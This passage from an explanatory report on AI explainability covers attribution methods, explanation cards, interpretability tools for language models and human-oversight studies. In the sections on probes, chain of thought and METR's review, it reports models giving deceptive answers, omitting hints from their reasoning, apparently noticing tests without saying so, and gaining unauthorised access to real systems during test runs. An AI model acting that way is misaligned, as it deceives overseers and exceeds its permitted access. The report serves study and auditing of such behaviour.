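The study gives SHAP the highest possible score for including every input that matters and no others, which seems to contradict Bilodeau and colleagues. The alarm example explains most of the difference, because "5 and 5" identifies the right inputs but still leads to a wrong prediction. LIME's low score for faithfulness also seems inconsistent with the experiments in which it was better than SHAP at predicting a model's behaviour.

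A company could reasonably use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, but should not use it to show that a particular explanation is true.

### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose adding the missing guarantees to the explanation. An explanation card states in plain language what the reader may and may not conclude.

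Their opening example is a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She gets a raise and plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will have the money at 34. She assumes the advice will still apply when she is older and earns more, and that saving too much cannot hurt. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions could be false.

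One card, made for a decision tree trained on old German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It says this will work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job might change the result. A bank may not want to include such an odd condition in a letter to customers, but it is part of the model even if the letter omits it.

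The card for Shapley values is meant for doctors. In one example from a heart disease model, the Shapley values for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. Yet when the researchers raised only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell, because the Shapley values for the other inputs changed too. The card therefore shows how much the prediction itself changes for similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor can see that the plot can't be used to tell how the model behaves.

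Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use the cards to help meet Article 13, and that deployers could build Article 86 explanations from them. The loan card seems practical, since software can fill in a template. The doctor's card is still fairly technical. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether either kind of card reduces misunderstandings.

### Which duties these methods can serve

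The right method depends on what a law expects people to do with the explanation.

| Duty | What could satisfy it | What an authority could check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | The points from a readable model, or an attribution with a fixed comparison group | Whether changing the cited factors raises the score more than changing others |
| Information about an automated decision (GDPR) | A counterfactual, with the range in which it holds | Whether the model gives the promised result |
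| Main elements of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A counterfactual or an attribution, with its limits stated | Both of the tests above, on that person's data |
| Correct interpretation by an overseer (AI Act, Article 14) | A readable model, or tested statements about how the output changes | Whether those statements hold on new cases |
| The legal rule behind a public decision (Italy) | A readable model | Whether a judge reaches the same result by hand |

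Post-hoc methods suit the first three duties best, because those duties concern decisions already made. The methods are a poor basis for the fourth unless the provider has tested them, since an overseer has to anticipate what the system will do. They cannot satisfy the Italian courts, which want to retrace the decision itself.

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check. An inspector could take a random sample of 300 letters, make the change each letter suggests in the applicant's file and run the model again. If the model then approves every applicant, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such letters are wrong.

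To test an attribution, the inspector has to change the cited factors in combination as well as one at a time. If a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, and either can trigger the alarm, removing just one changes nothing, so she would conclude that neither mattered. She should also ask the provider to choose its method and comparison group before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the ones that produce convenient reasons.

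For image classifiers, an inspector can cover part of a scan and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the region matters, but the test doesn't show what the model detected there. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map might think the model had recognised the dog's face.

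All of these tests require the exact version of the model that made the decision. Even if a lender has kept the application and its stated reasons for refusing it, as Regulation B requires, an inspector cannot rerun the decision once the lender has deleted that version.

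## Faithful explanations of large language models

An inspector can test a loan model by changing one field of an application and running the model again. A language model reads free text, which a tester could edit in countless ways, and it may answer with a paragraph instead of a score. The recruitment tool that gave an applicant 71 points also commented that she had little experience leading teams. To find out whether that was the real reason for the score, someone has to investigate the model itself.

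The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. Activations encode the model's intermediate results, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but nobody can read them directly. Most of the methods below are meant to make activations readable. Another uses the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

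People want different things from these methods. A researcher may want to detect a known property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. An employer may want an explanation of one output. A regulator might want a guarantee that a model has no unanticipated dangerous behaviour, but no current method can provide one.

### Probes for known concepts

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether a concept is present. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations, and fits the weights w and b in

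p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This calculation is tiny compared with the model's own, so a probe can run on every answer while the model works.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained a probe to detect deceptive answers from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

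Those figures are less impressive if deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

A probe also responds to whatever distinguishes its training examples. If all the deceptive examples came from role-playing games, the probe may have learned to detect role play. A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model used it. For example, a probe might find an applicant's sex in the recruitment tool's activations even if the score does not depend on it.

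### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who doesn't know what to look for cannot train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list the concepts in an activation without a researcher having to name them first. They approximate each activation as a weighted sum,

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

The directions dᵢ, called features, are the same for every text, but the strengths aᵢ vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Training adjusts the features so that a few of them can closely reproduce each activation. A person or another language model then reads passages in which a feature is strong and labels the feature, for example as "leadership". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage and makes the process less reliable.

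Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fell in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the autoencoders initially looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but that simpler methods did about as well.

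It is also hard to tell whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses, because the true features of a real model are unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than artificial data, but the result is a reason to distrust a list of sensible labels, since readers cannot tell from the list which features are missing.

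*Circuits Updates* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, included early work in June on a variant of the method called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not show which of them led to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traced features through to the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The method, circuit tracing, uses a "replacement model" in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. Software graphs the features that contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. Researchers then prune the graph, label the features and group related ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they have to check it by suppressing or activating features in the original.

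One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph indicated that the model inferred Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas and "capital", though it also used a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful for this prompt, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer as predicted.

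Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they identified only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original perfectly, so the graphs include uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which move information between tokens, without explaining them.

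That gap would matter for the recruitment tool. A job advertisement and a CV may contain a thousand words, compared with nine in the Dallas prompt. The employer mainly wants to know why the model gave weight to one line of the CV rather than another. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, also tests the method on simple behaviours, in an 18-layer model.

Outside researchers can use the method on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for this, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, later published replications and extensions. The main obstacle is the expertise required, since even the interface for viewing the graphs takes time to learn.

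### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match, measured by

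share of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared distance of activations from their average).

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is a perfect match. The evaluated autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the intervention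 worked only about half the time.

The method also helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers followed this lead to the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not.

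Descriptions can also contain false details, so a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even then, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An expert can learn to rely on the theme and check whether claims recur, but a recruiter who sees only one fluent paragraph has no reason to doubt its details.

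A more basic objection is that training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, which they can do without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

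In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested in November whether the descriptions reveal what an auditor needs to know. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed its square and reran the model to see whether the square had caused the mistake. Another language model then had to work out the cause from a description of the activation at the square.

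Its judgements improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither more training nor changes to the method produced a clear further gain. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, in which case translating them better would not help.

The descriptions did better at revealing information the model contained but could not output. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the essay itself. Rewarding true claims near the end of training reduced false details, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. Describing every token of a long transcript still takes too much compute.

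### Reading the chain of thought

Anyone who can read a model's answer can also read its chain of thought, but the chain of thought may not include what influenced the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A reader therefore could not rule out a hint's influence just because the chain of thought did not mention it.

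Testing whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint probably understates how faithful chains of thought are on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so it can easily leave the hint out. If it has to write out ten steps of arithmetic to get the right answer, the answer depends on those steps and a reader can check them.

Newer evidence shows that omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports unfaithful chains of thought in answers to ordinary prompts, and many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing recount a different kind of example, in which descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8's activations suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader during training, though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

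A model's explanation can influence its answer only if the model writes the explanation first. If the recruitment tool writes "71" and then its comment about leadership, the comment cannot have caused the score. If the comment comes first, the score may depend on it. The provider can easily choose this order, which makes a faithful comment possible but does not guarantee one.

### Changing the prompt and running the model again

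Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether methods that read activations help anyone predict what a model will do. They first collected unexpected behaviours and established their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of a short function that generates random numbers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

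The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro led to the same conclusion.

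The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This result seriously weakens the hope that readable activations will let operators anticipate a model's behaviour. It does not count against circuit tracing, because the experiment excluded methods that intervene in the model. In earlier experiments, the same kinds of tools had helped auditors look for hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools may be more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting the result.

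Editing the prompt is a good way to explain an output, and it requires no access to the model's activations. For example, an employer could add a line to the application saying that the applicant had led a team of six, and see whether her score of 71 rises. An automated investigation, with 5 to 15 edits and repeated runs of each, cost roughly $1 to $2, and cheaper models could do it for less than a tenth of that.

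One new score would prove little, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the tool puts her above the cut-off in half of 30 runs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so a small change after the edit could be chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 points.

An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Adding a line about leading a team makes the CV longer and may suggest that the applicant is older. An experiment can show that the edit changed the result, but the written explanation of it may claim more than the experiment showed. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their own explanations to be partly wrong, so they used only the measured results as the correct answers in their tests.

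### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

All these methods start from an output or a concept that somebody has already noticed. Ruling out behaviour that nobody has noticed is a different task, and Anthropic attempted part of it in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The evidence included experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company had trained its current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

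Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed this evidence for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

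The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Someone can be fairly sure that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe without knowing what it would do if it could. A regulator could easily confuse these two kinds of knowledge. Evidence of limited ability also goes out of date as models improve, whereas an adequate understanding of a model's aims would remain useful.

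More testing does not solve the problem by itself because, as with weapons trials, a clean record limits the likely failure rate only in conditions like those of the tests. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in March, mainly over how sensitive its alignment assessment was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which Claude apparently thought it was being tested but did not say so. Such a case gives an auditor a reason to discount a particular clean result, but it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

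Even a search for a known kind of event can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for test runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence about those transcripts, but it cannot rule out other kinds of behaviour or future incidents.

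In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. An outside expert can therefore find a company's evidence inadequate, as METR did, without an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

### What researchers, deployers and operators can obtain now

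| Aim | Researcher with the model's weights | Deployer | Operator at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a known property | A probe with measured error rates | Tests of behaviour, or a probe if the provider supplies one | An alarm, if the provider or deployer has built one in |
| Explain one output | A partial account of the mechanism for some prompts, plus experiments with edited prompts | Experiments with edited prompts | The model's comment or chain of thought, which may omit the cause |
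| Guarantee the absence of unknown behaviour | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Much of the difference between researchers and deployers comes from their access to a model's internals. An employer that uses a closed model over the internet doesn't receive its activations, so it cannot train a probe or trace a circuit. A company that builds its recruitment tool on an open-weight model has more options. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, links to training code for natural language autoencoders and lets people try them on several open models.

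Such a company would probably also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder made for the original model still works after light fine-tuning, with a noticeable loss of quality only in the largest model they tested. The autoencoder could reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning before the new model had written anything. It detected a harmful side effect of fine-tuning better than a method that used only the model's outputs, but not as well as the best methods for comparing models.

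Explaining a model's behaviour can be slow even with full access to the model. On 4 August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the nine transcripts, appeared 80 days later, on 23 October. The analysis presumably did not take all of that time, but Anthropic had the model's weights and a team of specialists, and few deployers have either.

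A recruiter has neither, and has perhaps two minutes for each application. The most practical way to explain a score to her would be a button that edits the application and reruns the tool. The provider could run 30 copies at the same time, so she might have the result within seconds. Before opening the next application, she could find out whether experience of leading a team would have raised the score of 71.

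## Whether explanations help operators understand

A recruiter who can edit and rerun applications could obtain true statements about an application's score of 71. Researchers have to test on people whether such statements would help her understand the tool, because that depends on her as well as the tool.

### Feeling and measuring understanding

People are poor judges of their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how zips and bicycles work, but lost confidence when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. It also cites Chromik and colleagues, who found that people felt they understood an AI system after seeing its explanations but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

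A questionnaire cannot detect whether people only feel that they understand an AI system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual explanations of AI systems with and without an AI-written commentary. The commentary raised both their perceived understanding and their trust, but those ratings might have risen just as much if the commentary had been wrong.

One of the three main ways researchers measure actual understanding is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the system's output for new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a variant, counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees one case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output after a change to the case. For example, a nurse who has seen a sepsis alarm and its explanation might predict whether the alarm would still sound if the patient had no fever.

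In error detection, the person sees outputs that include mistakes and has to notice or correct them. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. If the system is right in a share a of cases, the person's overall accuracy is

a × r + (1 − a) × c,

where r is how often the person decides correctly when the system is right, and c is how often they do so when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything has r = 1 and c = 0.

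Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when explanations make operators worse at catching the system's mistakes. Suppose a system is right 84% of the time, and adding explanations raises r, operators' accuracy when the system is right, by one percentage point but lowers c, their accuracy when it is wrong, by five. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5).

Tests on people are slow, so some researchers have tried using language models as substitute users. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found that even their best substitute was off by 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on an AI's answer. A language model can also predict another system's output without using the explanation. Simulated users did better at ranking in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), where all 14 models tested tended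 to order three conditions the way people had on one task. They may therefore help a provider choose between designs, but they cannot show that an operator, such as a nurse, understands a system's alarm.

### A price formula that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight inputs, but gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

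People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Information overload was the likely cause, because the difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a note pointed out the odd layout. People who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the formula's prices and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

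The participants were laypeople paid a small flat fee, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms. Even so, the result shows that predicting a system's output and catching its mistakes are different skills. An operator could do well in a simulation test on ordinary cases and still miss the system's mistake on an unusual one.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations produce better understanding. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, and highlighted the part of each graph that had supposedly decided its class. The researchers had built the AI, so they knew which part it used and could control how much of that part they highlighted. Each person practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for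 20 more.

| Overlap with the part that mattered | Correct predictions, on average | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get about 50% of the predictions right. With perfectly faithful highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which a guesser would manage only about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others did no better than chance, so a faithful explanation was not enough for them. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The other 11 predicted well without knowing it, like the worker in the packing plant.

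Of the people who saw perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, and operators usually cannot tell whether it is.

Language models' own explanations have a similar effect on confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. After the volunteers read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain is much smaller than the rise in confidence, and small enough to be due to chance in a study of this size, though Hong and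 Roth regard it as evidence that explanations help.

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question. They sometimes misled people. After reading that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that it would judge police work dangerous.

### Explanations of wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) directly tested how people rely on an AI about as accurate as they are. Its 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the words that had influenced the AI reached 88%.

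Working with the AI helped people, but explaining its answers brought no measurable further improvement on any of the tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations there improved people's decisions when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be sceptical of the AI.

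In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. About half saw only the AI's predictions, and the rest also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray behind them. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports these changes in percentage points:

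| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps meant to explain its predictions highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions, but the heatmaps hardly helped, even though they made the problem about as obvious as a heatmap can. The study was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average, so its results may not predict behaviour on a ward.

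A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### Recruiters who knew that the AI discriminated

Operators sometimes understand a fault and follow the system anyway. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, either alone or with one of two AI systems. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" AI used neither.

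The researchers told participants whether they had the generic AI or the fair one, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had counted, using the explanation method LIME. Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

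Incentives probably contributed. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI was more accurate in validation (about 91% compared with 84.5%). In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. A better explanation would not have changed much, since it would have told the recruiters what they already knew.

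### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a nurse treats a healthy patient because of a false sepsis alert. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a septic patient because no alert sounded. Explanations that appear only with an alert cannot prevent errors of omission, since those errors occur when there is no alert.

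Even experienced operators can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often, which would probably make its errors harder to notice.

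Language models cause the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model gave them wrong answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

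Research on whether explanations help operators is inconsistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that some explanations help people use AI more efficiently while others increase overreliance. This may be partly because explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A pilot can easily check a box that an AI draws around a runway, but a doctor given a heatmap of an X-ray still has to diagnose the patient.

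Another remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. In the third apartment experiment, people made their own estimates first. Those who saw the formula's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. But cognitive forcing takes time. A recruiter who must judge all 800 applications before seeing their scores saves no work by using the tool.

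### Time pressure, workload and loss of skill

Automation bias is most dangerous when an operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). These conditions are common on a hospital ward. Suppose a nurse gets 20 sepsis alarms in a shift and needs six minutes to check each one properly. The checks would take two hours, and at the 14% rate of correct alarms calculated earlier, about 17 of them would find nothing. She will probably start checking less thoroughly or ignoring alarms. If each alarm came with an explanation that took a minute to read, she would need another 20 minutes. The FDA's treatment of urgent software reflects the same concern.

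Most experiments last less than an hour, so they reveal little about how skills change over years. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* warns that overseers may gradually lose the ability to catch errors, and recommends that hospitals maintain pathologists' expertise. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* says that language models can improve trainees' immediate diagnostic performance but may leave them less practised at forming their own hypotheses.

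Similarly, if the recruiter spends two years reading only the 40 highest-scoring applications, she gets no practice at recognising a good applicant with a low score.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by the policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can judge whether an algorithm's output is correct, an ability they mostly lack. As a result, they follow bad advice and override good advice. American judges, for instance, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards others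 with the same risk score.

Even careful operators can struggle to check an algorithm's predictions. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the staff to check it, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Operators can also gain little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

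Green next argues that oversight rules can do harm even when the overseers do their best. The rules make a flawed system seem safe, and so easier to adopt, and they shift the blame to the operator. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the rearrest tool discussed earlier, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it doesn't change decisions, and that if it does, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

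Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further but had not chosen the system.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula estimated the price of one unusual apartment more accurately than the formula did, but less accurately than people who had never seen it. Reviewers in the Texas Medicare pilot reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve treatment. Human oversight can work, but legislatures cannot assume that it will. Green would keep human overseers but treat their oversight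 as ineffective until an agency shows otherwise.

### Training, interfaces and institutions

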